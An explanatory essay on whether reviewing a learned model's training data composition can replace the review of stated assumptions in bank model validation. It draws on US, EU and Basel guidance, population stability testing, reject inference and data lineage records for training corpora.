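# Reviewing training data composition as a substitute for reviewing model assumptions

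## What a bank's model reviewer checks, and what changes when a model is learned from data

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price securities and to spot fraud. Before a bank relies on a model, someone sufficiently independent of its developers examines it, a process called model validation. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Federal Reserve and two other US federal regulators, divides validation into three parts. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well as customers, products and markets change. Conceptual soundness review assesses the model's design, assumptions and data selection rather than its results.

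An assumption, in this setting, is a stated claim about the world or the data that a model's output depends on and that a reviewer can test separately. A classical model comes with a list of assumptions, but a model learned from data, such as the language model behind a chatbot, comes with very few, because its developers choose a general learning procedure and a set of examples and leave the rest to the procedure. They can give a reviewer a record of training data composition, which describes what the training set contains, from which sources and in what proportions. Some reviewers now use this record in place of a list of assumptions.

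### The assumptions in a loan model

Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating the chance that a borrower will default. Write p for that chance. The odds of default are p/(1 − p), and the model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of facts about the borrower:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are facts about the borrower, such as income or past missed payments, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights b to match the record of past loans as closely as possible. If x₁ is the borrower's debt as a percentage of income and its weight is 0.04, an increase of ten percentage points adds 0.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. This raises a 2% chance of default to about 3%, and a 20% chance to about 27%.

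A developer who proposes this formula makes at least four claims. First, the chosen variables cover what matters for default. Second, the log-odds are linear in each variable, so going from 10% to 20% debt changes them as much as going from 50% to 60%. Third, the loans are independent once the model has taken the variables into account, so one borrower's default doesn't help predict another's. Fourth, the relation between the variables and default is stable, so it will hold for next year's loans as it did for the old ones.

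| Assumption | A test of it alone | Where it confines the model | The error if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen variables | Add a variable that the developer left out, such as time in the current job, and see whether the fit improves | Borrowers about whom the bank holds the same facts | Consistent error for groups that differ on the missing variable |
| Linear log-odds | Sort borrowers into bands by debt and plot the actual log-odds of default in each band | The range of debt in the development sample | If risk accelerates with debt, estimates too low for the most indebted |
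| Independent cases | Look for clusters of default by employer, region or month | Portfolios without a large common exposure | A sound average, with bad years far worse than the forecast |
| Stable relation | Fit the model on older loans and predict newer ones | Products and economic conditions like those in the sample | Errors that mostly run in one direction once conditions change |

The independence assumption shows how much a single line in such a list can affect estimated risk. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans, each with a 3% chance of default. It should expect 30 defaults. If the loans are independent, the standard deviation is about 5, so a year with 50 defaults would be extraordinary. But if each pair of loans has a correlation of just 0.02, perhaps because many of the borrowers work in one industry, the standard deviation rises to about 25, and 50 defaults becomes an ordinary bad year.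 The expected number is still 30. Outcomes analysis over a few calm years would probably miss the problem, but a reviewer who reads "independent cases" in the model's documentation would know to ask about it at the start of the review.

A stated assumption is useful to a reviewer in four ways, and a substitute might be useful in only some of them.

A model assumption is fixed before the results on new loans are known. Once a developer has written down that log-odds are linear in debt, a bad result on those loans counts against the assumption, and nobody can quietly swap it for one that fits better. This holds only for loans the developer held back or had not yet seen, because developers commonly try several sets of variables on the same records before settling on one.

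A reviewer can also test an assumption separately, without accepting or running the rest of the model. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, pointed out that the right statistical test depends on the model's distributional assumptions. Without an assumption, it is hard to know which test to run. They also warned that statistical tests often cannot settle whether a hypothesis is true, and advised banks to use several.

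The same regulators said that a model's assumptions may limit its use to a narrow set of circumstances, and that decision makers need to know which ones. For example, a lender whose model was built on salaried borrowers has a written reason not to use it for self-employed borrowers.

Finally, a stated assumption implies how the model fails when the assumption is false, as in the last column of the table, and the kind of failure suggests the remedy. A bank that doubts linearity can cap lending to heavily indebted borrowers. That cap would do little for a bank that doubts independence, which can instead hold more capital against a bad year.

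### What US regulators ask for

The 2011 guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7 after the number of its Federal Reserve letter, was the main US text on the subject for fifteen years. In it, regulators treated data as something to judge against a theory. Developers were expected to show that their data suited the model and agreed with "the theory behind the approach", and to track any ways in which the data did not represent the bank's own portfolio. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook booklet for bank examiners, lists the assumptions, the theoretical approach, and the coverage and sources of the data as separate items that sound model documentation typically includes. The reviewer therefore read the data record alongside the theory. Without a theory, the reviewer still has the data record but has lost the standard for judging it.

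On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is shorter and milder. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, although they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. Lawyers at Davis Polk describe this as a deliberate change, since examiners had long treated SR 11-7 as though it were law.

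The regulators now list data selection among the design choices that a validator should assess and document when reviewing conceptual soundness, along with key modeling choices, assumptions and qualitative judgments. They also allow that for some models, studying the theory may be less practical than other assessments, such as benchmarking against other models or using interpretability measures, which estimate how a model's inputs or internal workings produce its output. This is a real concession to machine learning, but it doesn't make data review a replacement for any other check, since validators should still assess both data selection and assumptions.

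The definition of a model also changed. In 2011 a model was defined as applying "theories, techniques, and assumptions" to data, while the 2026 definition includes only theories. The shorter wording doesn't support much of a conclusion, because the regulators still describe models as based on assumptions and say that a model's inherent risk grows with the number of assumptions it needs. That criterion fits learned models poorly, because a model with almost no stated assumptions would be rated low risk on it, and only the separate criterion of complexity would raise the rating.

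SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because the regulators consider both new and quickly changing. It does cover a machine-learned credit model that outputs only a probability. For anything the guidance excludes, the regulators leave each bank to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices.

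The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, said that the regulators would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Seven months later they had apparently not published it. The OCC's own list, *2026 Bulletins* (2026), shows no such request up to 13 November. One number is missing from the list, between the bulletins of 17 and 23 April, but it is unlikely to be the request, because *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a May note by lawyers at Goodwin, still described the request as a plan. The note also reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

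In *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence". Following a recent executive order, that term covers everything the agency used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, and a bank's data governance may address quality, lineage (the recorded path of data from its source to its use) and representativeness (how closely the development sample matches the population to which the bank will apply the model). The framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks. A validator reviewing a language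 model therefore has terms for describing its data but no agreed account of what a conceptual soundness review should contain.

### How a learned model comes by its behavior

Moving from regression to machine learning can remove some assumptions and leave others in place. If the lender replaces its formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it, the model no longer assumes linearity, because the trees can fit curved relationships in the loan records. It still assumes stability, since any model fitted to old loans relies on new ones behaving like them. The lender also still chooses which variables to include. The reviewer can still check these remaining assumptions.

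A large language model gives a reviewer far fewer stated assumptions to check. It is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and no developer wrote any of them down as a claim about the world. It is also general-purpose, meaning that its developers didn't train it for a single task and people use it for many. A claim such as "the relation between these variables and default is stable" needs a defined outcome and population, and a general-purpose model has neither.

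Developers usually train such a model in stages. In pretraining, a program runs the network over a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the network assigns to the word that comes next. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a far smaller set of example prompts and responses, the fine-tuning data, which demonstrate the behavior the developer wants. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and adjusts the parameters to favor responses like it. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code against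 tests, or a second model trained on preference data. A reviewer can inspect the prompts and the grader for this last stage in advance, but not the responses the model learns from, because the model produces them during training.

### The substitution thesis

The argument for reviewing data starts from the fact that models with the same design and training procedure can learn very different things. A network trained on chess games will predict chess moves, and the same kind of network trained on French text will write French. The difference in their abilities comes from the data, so a developer's beliefs about the world enter the model through the choice of data. A developer who trains a model on ten years of loans from one region is in effect assuming that future loans will resemble them, and one who makes medical text a twentieth of a corpus is assuming that a twentieth is enough. So if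 data determines what a model learns, a review of the data is a review of the model's assumptions.

The strongest version of the thesis is that training data can give a reviewer everything that a stated assumption did. The developer settles the dataset before training starts, and a reviewer can examine it without running the model. Gaps in the data show which uses to avoid, and its errors and imbalances show which way the model will go wrong. The idea has some support in the industry. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reported that a proposal by the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council for describing data and its sources was starting to take off.

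Taken literally, though, the premise is false, because at least three other parts of training shape what a model learns from its data.

One is the architecture, the form of the model. Suppose that no borrower in the lender's records has debt above 50% of income, and an applicant arrives with 70%. Logistic regression extends its straight line and, with the weight used earlier, gives the applicant more than twice the odds of default of a borrower at 50%. Gradient-boosted trees usually cannot split above the highest value in the records, so they give the applicant the same estimate as the borrower at 50%. Both models learned from the same data, so a record of that data would not show which estimate to expect.

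The objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, matters just as much. If 97 of 100 similar loans lose nothing and the other three lose $10,000 each, a model trained to minimize squared error will predict the mean loss, $300 per loan. A model trained to minimize absolute error will instead predict the median, which is zero, so a bank that used it to set reserves would set aside nothing for these loans.

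A large network can often fit the same training examples with many different parameter settings, which may give different outputs on other data. The settings the developer ends up with depend on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the random starting values.

A weaker version of the thesis still holds. If two models share an architecture, objective and optimizer, any difference between them must come from their data or from chance. A developer who discloses the data and the whole training procedure has then disclosed what produced the model. But a reviewer must also be able to predict the model's behavior from that record, which is a stronger condition. A file's checksum, a short code computed to detect changes, depends only on the file's contents, yet nobody can guess it by reading the file. An experienced lender, by contrast, can read a loan file and say roughly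 what a model fitted to it will get wrong. Where a large model's training data falls between these two cases is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a pretraining corpus and a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

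## A credit scorecard: testing whether the sample represents the customers

Data review works best on a loan model like the logistic regression described above. Banks call such a model a scorecard because it assigns points for each fact about an applicant and converts the total into an estimated chance of default. A reviewer can check whether the people in a scorecard's data resemble the people the bank will score, and can catch a bad sample this way.

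### The development sample and the target population

Scorecards commonly use only five to fifteen facts about each applicant, and developers typically fit them to between 1,000 and 100,000 cases, according to *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie, 2022). The paper's example uses ten facts, including age, income, total debt, the number of recent credit enquiries and whether the applicant is already a customer.

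Suppose a bank wants a scorecard for personal loans. Its developers take the 20,000 loans the bank granted in 2024, record what the bank knew about each borrower on the day of the decision, and check whether the borrower defaulted within 12 months. These loans are the development sample. The time window runs from January 2024 to December 2025, when the 12 months end for the last loans. The target population is everyone who will apply for a personal loan while the scorecard is in use, perhaps from 2026 to 2029.

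The bank will not know how its January 2026 loans turned out until January 2027, but it already knows who applied, so it can compare those applicants with the development sample immediately. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks use such comparisons to get some warning about a scorecard before the outcomes are known.

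### What European authorities ask banks to compare

European authorities give more detail than SR 26-2 on what to compare, at least for the models that banks use to calculate their required capital. EU law requires the data behind such a model to represent the bank's actual borrowers or loans. The European Banking Authority (EBA) *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017) explain how to show this. PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default.

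The EBA tells banks to compare the development sample with the "application portfolio", meaning the loans within the model's scope when the bank makes its estimates. The comparison covers the types of loan, the definition of default, the distribution of the relevant risk characteristics, and the bank's policies for granting loans and recovering bad debts. Banks should name their statistical tests in their internal policies. They should also check that the development sample adequately reflects the range of values in the current portfolio. If the sample stops at debts of 50% of income but some current borrowers are at 70%, the bank would have to address the gap.

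A representative sample can contain a larger share of defaulters than the portfolio does. Defaults are rare, and developers need enough of them to fit a model, so the EBA allows this if the bank documents the difference. It is stricter later, when the bank sets the overall level of its default estimates. The bank should then also compare economic conditions and, if the data are not representative enough, correct the bias and add a margin of conservatism.

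In its *Guide to internal models* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) applies the same requirement to the large banks it supervises. It also expects developers to measure a model's performance on loans that were not used to fit it, including loans from a different period where there are enough data. They should also check that the model performs adequately on each important part of the lending it covers, such as a region, a product or self-employed borrowers.

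The guide, last updated in June 2026, has a part on machine learning, by which the ECB means complex models with limited explainability, excluding logistic regression. For these models, the ECB considers it best practice to set standards for judging whether the types (text, for example), amounts and sources of data suit the technique. It also expects banks to look for missing values and possible sources of bias in the inputs, and to define precisely what the model is for. These checks are in addition to the ordinary ones, so a bank that moves from a scorecard to a more complex model still has to show that its data represent its borrowers.

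This may become somewhat easier. In a February discussion paper, the EBA (2026) considered giving banks more flexibility over the data they use to develop default and loss models. The data used to test a model's performance would still have to be representative, because unrepresentative data can bias the results. In a response on the EBA's website, an organization objected on its members' behalf that some of the proposals, including those on representativeness, could add to banks' workload or conservatism without capturing risk any better.

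### The population stability index

The most common measure of whether applicants have changed is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts applicants into bands, usually by score, and compares the share in each band with the share in the development sample:

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ)·ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of the development sample in band i, aᵢ is the share of current applicants in that band, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive if a band's share has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so every change adds to the total. The index is zero only if no share has changed.

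Suppose 20% of the development sample had low scores, 50% medium and 30% high. The table shows the index after two possible shifts toward riskier applicants.

| Score band | Development share | Share after a small shift | Added to PSI | Share after a larger shift | Added to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 40% | 0.139 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 | 15% | 0.104 |
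| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.25 |

A bank customarily takes no action if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and considers rebuilding the scorecard if it is above 0.25. Under this rule, the small shift, in which a tenth of all applicants have in effect moved from the top band to the bottom one, needs no action. The larger shift has an index of 0.248 before rounding, just below the upper threshold.

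These thresholds have little statistical basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 work by Lewis, who offered them in an example without stating a hypothesis to test. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that banks were using them without regard to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

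Both error rates depend on the number of applicants. Even if the population has not changed, a sample will differ from it by chance, and the index will average roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the sample size. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that average is about 0.18. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case with equal bands, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time, so a bank with a very small portfolio could often rebuild a sound scorecard unnecessarily.

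Large samples have the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, ran a million simulations at each of four sample sizes from 1,000 to 1 million, again with ten equal bands and no change in the population. The index never reached 0.10. With 100,000 applicants, chance alone takes it above about 0.00017 only one time in twenty, so a bank that waits for 0.10 is ignoring index values hundreds of times larger than chance would explain. Ignoring them may be reasonable, since a real change can be too small to matter. But then the bank should base its threshold on how much change it can tolerate, and 0.10 doesn't correspond to any particular tolerance.

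The index also depends on the choice of bands. In another of du Pisanie and Visagie's examples, each of ten bands holds 10% of the development sample, while the shares of current applicants alternate between 5% and 15%. The index is 0.275, high enough to warrant a new scorecard. If the bank merges neighboring bands into five, each holds 20% of both the development sample and the current applicants, and the index drops to zero.

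The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is an older alternative. It adds up each sample's shares from the lowest band upward and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. In the larger shift above, the totals are 20%, 70% and 100% in the development sample and 40%, 85% and 100% now, so the largest gap is 20 percentage points. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. For banded data, this probability depends on the shares, so the bank has to simulate it or use a version of the test made for such data. The bands also need a natural order, so the test doesn't work for facts such as whether someone applied online or in a branch.

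The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is too sensitive when there are many applicants. Du Pisanie and colleagues considered a sample of 100,000 in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a bank relying on it would declare the population unstable over a change few lenders would care about. The PSI for the same change is about 0.0001.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank should first state the largest change it would accept in any band's share, say five percentage points, and then test whether the actual change is larger. The test's critical value depends on the sample size and the number of bands. The tolerance also limits the change in risk: if borrowers in the three bands default at rates of 8%, 3% and 1%, shifting each share by up to five points can change the average default rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. "The sample is representative"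 then becomes a proper assumption, because the bank has defined it in advance and a reviewer can test it without running the scorecard.

### When the customers look the same but behave differently

A scorecard can pass all these tests and still be badly wrong. With default rates of 8%, 3% and 1%, the scorecard forecasts 340 defaults among 10,000 borrowers with the same mix of scores as the development sample. After the larger shift, it forecasts 470. If people in each band still default at the old rates, that forecast is right, even though the index is close to the threshold for a rebuild. If instead the mix still matches the development sample but a recession doubles the default rate in every band, the index will be zero even though there will be 680 defaults, twice the forecast.

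The index depends only on who the applicants are, but the scorecard's accuracy also depends on whether similar people still repay at the same rate. The regression assumes that this relation is stable. Du Pisanie and Visagie set aside changes in the relation because the index can't detect them, and say that a bank needs other measures to do so. Outcomes analysis will detect them, but only after the loans have had time to go bad. The ECB's test on a different period can show whether the relation held through past changes in the economy, though it can't rule out a new one.

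The way banks compute the index causes two smaller problems. If applicants become younger, which raises their estimated risk, and also richer, which lowers it, the two changes can cancel out in the scores. A bank should therefore test each fact about applicants, such as age or income, as well as the total score. The index can also rise when nobody's ability to repay has changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for its marketing, so every applicant has one more recent enquiry and the scorecard rates them as riskier.

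### Applicants the bank turned away

A more serious gap in the development sample is that it contains only people who got loans from the bank, while the bank will use the scorecard to assess everyone who applies. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, because they never got the loan.

The EBA's comparison does not fill this gap, because the application portfolio also contains only loans that the bank granted. Using granted loans makes sense for calculating capital, which a bank holds against its actual loans, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to lend to. The EBA comes closest to addressing the problem when it has banks check whether their lending standards changed during the period the data covers and compare the loans from before and after.

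Lenders have developed several methods, together called reject inference, for estimating the missing outcomes. In a simple version, the developers fit a model to the accepted applicants, use it to estimate a chance of default for each rejected one, and then refit the scorecard on both groups. The method relies on an assumption:

P(default | x, accepted) = P(default | x, rejected)

In words, an accepted and a rejected applicant with the same recorded facts x are equally likely to default. This holds if the bank used no other information relevant to default in its past decisions. It fails if loan officers noticed something relevant that they didn't record.

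Imagine 1,000 applicants with the same debt and income. After interviews, loan officers accept the 400 who seem most reliable, and 20 of them, or 5%, default. Suppose 72 of the other 600, or 12%, would have defaulted. The true rate for the whole group is then 9.2%, but the rate in the development sample is 5%, and simple reject inference will assign the same 5% to the rejected applicants. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to everyone in the group, it will see nearly twice as many defaults as it forecast. The PSI for applicants will still be zero, because the people applying haven't changed.

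The bank could instead assume that rejected applicants default at twice the rate of accepted ones. This would raise the estimate to 8%, closer to the truth, but nothing in the sample supports the figure of two. Better evidence has to come from outside the sample. The bank can look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans may have had different terms. It can also lend to a random selection of people it would normally reject, accepting the extra losses in exchange for the information. Where the bank has always rejected everyone, such as above a certain level of debt, it has no comparable borrowers, and the scorecard can only extend the pattern among borrowers below that level.

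A scorecard's data record is useful because the reviewer can compare it with what the bank has said about whom it will score and which facts it will use. The reviewer can then check whether the sample covers both. Where outcomes are missing, the reviewer has to judge an assumption instead.

### Why the comparison breaks down for a general-purpose model

To calculate a PSI, a reviewer needs the development shares, the current shares and a set of bands. All three are hard to establish for a general-purpose language model.

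A general-purpose model has no defined target population, so there are no current shares to use. Anyone may write to a chatbot about anything, and other companies build the same model into products that its developer may know little about. A lender can count its applicants for personal loans, but nobody has a list of the requests that a general-purpose model will receive. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the data for a high-risk system should be representative in view of its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose.

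The bands are just as hard to choose. A scorecard has a fixed list of perhaps ten inputs, and every applicant has a value for each, but text has no such list. A reviewer could sort text by language, topic, length, politeness, difficulty or thousands of other features, and two collections could match on all of those while differing in something that matters, such as how often the writer is mistaken about a basic fact. Merging ten bands into five took a scorecard's index from 0.275 to zero, and text can be banded in so many more ways that a reviewer could probably find bands to support almost any conclusion.

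People also bring new tasks to a language model. If a band was empty in the development sample and has members now, the formula divides by zero and the index is infinite. For a scorecard, that is a fair warning, since the bank has no evidence about such borrowers. But a language model may handle a request unlike anything in its training data by combining things it learned separately, or it may fail, and a reviewer can't tell which from the empty band.

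The biggest difficulty is that developers choose training text that is unlike the conversations in which people will use the model. A pretraining corpus consists largely of web pages, books and computer code, because they contain most written knowledge. Suppose that a corpus is 85% documents, 14% code and 1% conversation, and that the model's inputs in use are 20% documents, 20% code and 60% conversation. The PSI is about 3.4, more than 13 times the level at which a bank would consider rebuilding a scorecard. Yet the model may work very well, and a developer who reduced the PSI by training only on chat logs would probably make it worse.

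Fine-tuning data look more like real conversations, but developers still choose the proportions to teach skills rather than to match demand. They may include far more mathematics problems than users will ever ask about. Scorecard developers do something similar when they include extra defaulters, but they know the true default rate and can adjust their estimates to match it. Nobody has a comparable correction for a language model trained on too much mathematics. A large difference between training data and use is therefore normal for these models, and its size does not measure how wrong they will be.

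### Defining one use

The best fix is to define one use for the model instead of asking whether the data represent everything people might do with it. The ECB similarly tells banks to define the intended applications of their machine learning models. A single use again gives the reviewer a population of inputs to compare with the examples on which the bank tested the model.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort customers' complaints by cause. It tested the model on 1,000 complaints that its staff had already sorted, of which 60% were about cards, 30% about mortgages and 10% about fraud. The model correctly sorted 96% of the card complaints, 92% of the mortgage complaints and 75% of the fraud complaints, so its overall accuracy was 92.7%. This quarter, however, 40% of complaints are about cards, 30% about mortgages and 30% about fraud. The PSI between the test set and the current complaints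 is 0.30. If accuracy on each type is unchanged, overall accuracy has fallen to 88.5%.

Here the comparison shows that the reported accuracy is too high for the complaints now coming in, and that the bank most needs more test cases about fraud. The test set had only 100 of these, so the true accuracy on fraud could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. The reviewer still has to choose the bands well, because if the model does badly on complaints written in Spanish and nobody has sorted them by language, the comparison will not reveal it.

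AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies that sort large samples of chatbot conversations by task. A developer with no single use in mind can check whether its tests cover the common tasks in similar proportions. This is weaker evidence because the studies describe the users of one product over a certain period, in broad categories such as "writing", and a bank's staff may use the same model quite differently. Matching the proportions also gives little weight to rare requests, some of which are the most dangerous, even though a task that makes up 0.1% of a billion conversations comes up a million times.

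In both versions of the repair, the reviewer compares test data with inputs, without using the training data. If they match, the bank has good reason to expect the test results to carry over to this use for as long as the inputs stay similar. The comparison is therefore a sound basis for outcomes analysis. It does not explain why the model confuses fraud with other complaints or how it will treat a new kind of complaint, which are questions for a conceptual soundness review.

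The reviewer does need the training record for one part of this work, checking whether the model was trained on the test complaints. The ECB expects the data used to measure how well a machine learning model generalizes to be independent of the data used to train it. If the training data included the test complaints, or close copies of them, the model may have memorized the answers, which would make its score too high even if the test set matches the bank's customers. A lender can rule this out for a scorecard by comparing two lists of loans, but for a language model it requires searching the whole training set.

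## BCBS 239: tracing data from source to report

A developer can search a training set for leaked test questions only if it has kept the files and knows which of them went into the model. Banks have had an international standard for similar records since 2013, covering the figures in their risk reports. The standard, *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on standards for its members to apply. Bankers call the document BCBS 239, after its number among the Committee's publications.

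### The 2008 crisis and the principles on data

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, many other banks could not quickly find out how much they stood to lose. Risk.net's *Risk glossary* attributes this to fragmented data. A large bank might have lent to Lehman through one subsidiary and traded derivatives with it through another, each with its own computer system and its own spelling of the name. The Basel Committee counted weak data systems among the most significant lessons of the crisis, because many banks could not add up their exposures (the amounts they could lose if a borrower or trading partner failed) across the whole group.

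The standard has 14 principles, 11 for banks and three for supervisors. The Committee first aimed it at global systemically important banks, whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. Banks designated in 2011 or 2012 had until January 2016 to comply, and those designated later got three years. The Committee also urged national supervisors to apply the principles to banks that matter mainly within one country. The Committee cannot make law, and some countries have not written the principles into their rules.

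The first six principles cover the data and the systems that hold it:

- **Governance.** The board approves the arrangements, provides the money and knows what the totals leave out. Independent staff with expertise in IT and data validate the process.
- **Architecture.** The systems work in a crisis as well as in normal times. Each customer has a consistent identifier across the group, and each kind of data has an owner who answers for its quality.
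- **Accuracy.** Controls on risk data are as strict as those on accounting data. Programs do most of the adding up, and the bank documents and justifies any manual workaround.
- **Completeness.** The totals include all material exposures, even promises to lend that do not yet appear on the balance sheet. The bank can break them down by business line, legal entity, industry or region.
- **Timeliness.** The bank can produce current totals as fast as the risk can change, which in a crisis may mean within the day.
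- **Adaptability.** The bank can answer questions that nobody planned for, such as its total exposure to a given list of countries on a given date.

### One exposure, from loan system to board report

For example, a shipping company borrows from two parts of a European bank. The Frankfurt office has lent it €40 million and promised another €30 million, which the company has not yet drawn. The New York subsidiary has lent it $22 million. The board allows no more than €80 million of exposure to any one borrower, and its monthly report lists the borrowers closest to that limit.

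A program copies these amounts from two loan systems. It converts the dollars at 1.10 to the euro, which gives €20 million. It counts half of the undrawn promise, or €15 million, because a company in trouble often draws on its credit before it fails. It then adds up everything under the company's name and reports €75 million.

The lineage of that figure is the record of every step in its calculation: the contract and system behind each amount, the exchange rate and its date, the rule for undrawn commitments, and the version of the program. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) sets the level of detail at the single attribute, often one column in a table. A bank can use this record to trace an error to its source, and an outside validator can do the same.

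Reconciliation is a separate check. The Basel Committee defines it as comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences, and the explanation matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose New York lists the shipping company under a former name, so the program misses that loan and the board sees €55 million. The bank's accounts, which identify borrowers by registration number, show €60 million of loans. The €5 million gap could be mistaken for a difference in timing. But when the bank tries to explain it, it finds that the risk figure includes €15 million for the undrawn promise, which the accounts do not count as a loan, and omits €20 million from New York. Once the bank corrects the name, the risk figure rises to €75 million and the gap triples to €15 million, but the bank can now explain the whole gap by the undrawn promise.

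### Compliance ten years after the deadline

Banks have found this much harder than a three-year deadline implied. An ECB review of 25 large banks, which began in 2016, found that none fully followed the principles. It also found that many monthly risk reports took 40 or more working days to produce, so a board would not have seen end-of-January figures until late March.

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) gives the latest full count, covering 31 global banks as of June 2022. Two banks fully complied with every principle, up from none in the previous report, from 2020. No principle had full compliance at all 31 banks, and several banks still lacked complete lineage. Average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports had slipped since 2019, though supervisors in some countries had become more intrusive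 and may have found more problems. Some banks rated themselves fully compliant during multi-year repairs to their data.

The Committee gave no new count in its January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. It said lineage was still a challenge because banks have old systems and scattered data, and because the path data take keeps changing. In April, Kutler (2026) wrote in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* that the job was "still not done".

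Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. The Committee found in 2023 that supervisors mostly sent letters or ordered independent reviews, and very rarely restricted a bank's business or raised its capital requirement. The ECB has since become stricter. In its 2024 guide, it treats a monthly or quarterly report that takes more than 20 working days as generally too late to act on, and warns of sanctions, higher capital requirements and, in severe cases, the removal of board members. In 2025 the ECB monitored all the banks it supervises directly, under an escalation process that can end in recurring fines, and reported gradual progress. Its plans for 2026 to 2028 include targeted on-site inspections, according to a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody. India's central bank has moved in the same direction with draft rules on data governance, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to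 appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026).

An AI developer can trace data through its processing more easily than these banks can, because its training data pass through a series of programs that it can run in order over fixed files, while a bank's figures change every day in systems inherited from mergers. Tracing the data back to their origin is harder for the developer, because a web corpus consists of pages by millions of people it has never dealt with, whereas a bank signed every contract in its loan book.

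### The same records for a training corpus

Supervisors already apply lineage rules to some training data. The Basel Committee extended its principles to banks' key risk models. The ECB's guide includes the data used to develop those models, and banks should periodically reconcile that data with its sources. The broader *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 and covers models in general, including those that use AI. OSFI expects the data to suit the model's intended use and institutions to document its lineage and provenance, meaning where it came from and under what terms. An insurer can do this for a claims model built on its own files, but for a language model it buys, it depends on the developer's records.

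For a pretraining corpus, the record would have to cover six steps. The developer starts with a crawl snapshot, a copy of many web pages that a program downloaded over a few weeks. Another program extracts readable text from each page and discards menus and layout code. Filters drop pages that look like spam or gibberish, and deduplication removes repeated copies. The developer then sets mixing weights, which determine how much of the training comes from each source. Finally, the training program processes the documents in some order and may repeat some sources.

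| Step | What the lineage record would hold | Check carried over from banking |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl snapshot | Address and download time of each page, checksum of each file | A named owner approves the list of files, and stored copies still match their checksums |
| Text extraction | Version and settings of the program, link from each text to its page | A second run on a sample gives the same text |
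| Filtering | Each rule or scoring model, its threshold, the reason for dropping each document | A second run keeps the same documents, and the amounts kept and dropped add up to the input |
| Deduplication | Definition of a duplicate, the groups found, the copy kept from each | Amounts before and after differ by exactly what the program removed |
| Mixing weights | Planned share of each source, who chose it and why | Planned shares match those in the training log |
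| Order and passes | Position of each document in training, number of times used | The amount processed equals each source's size times its passes |

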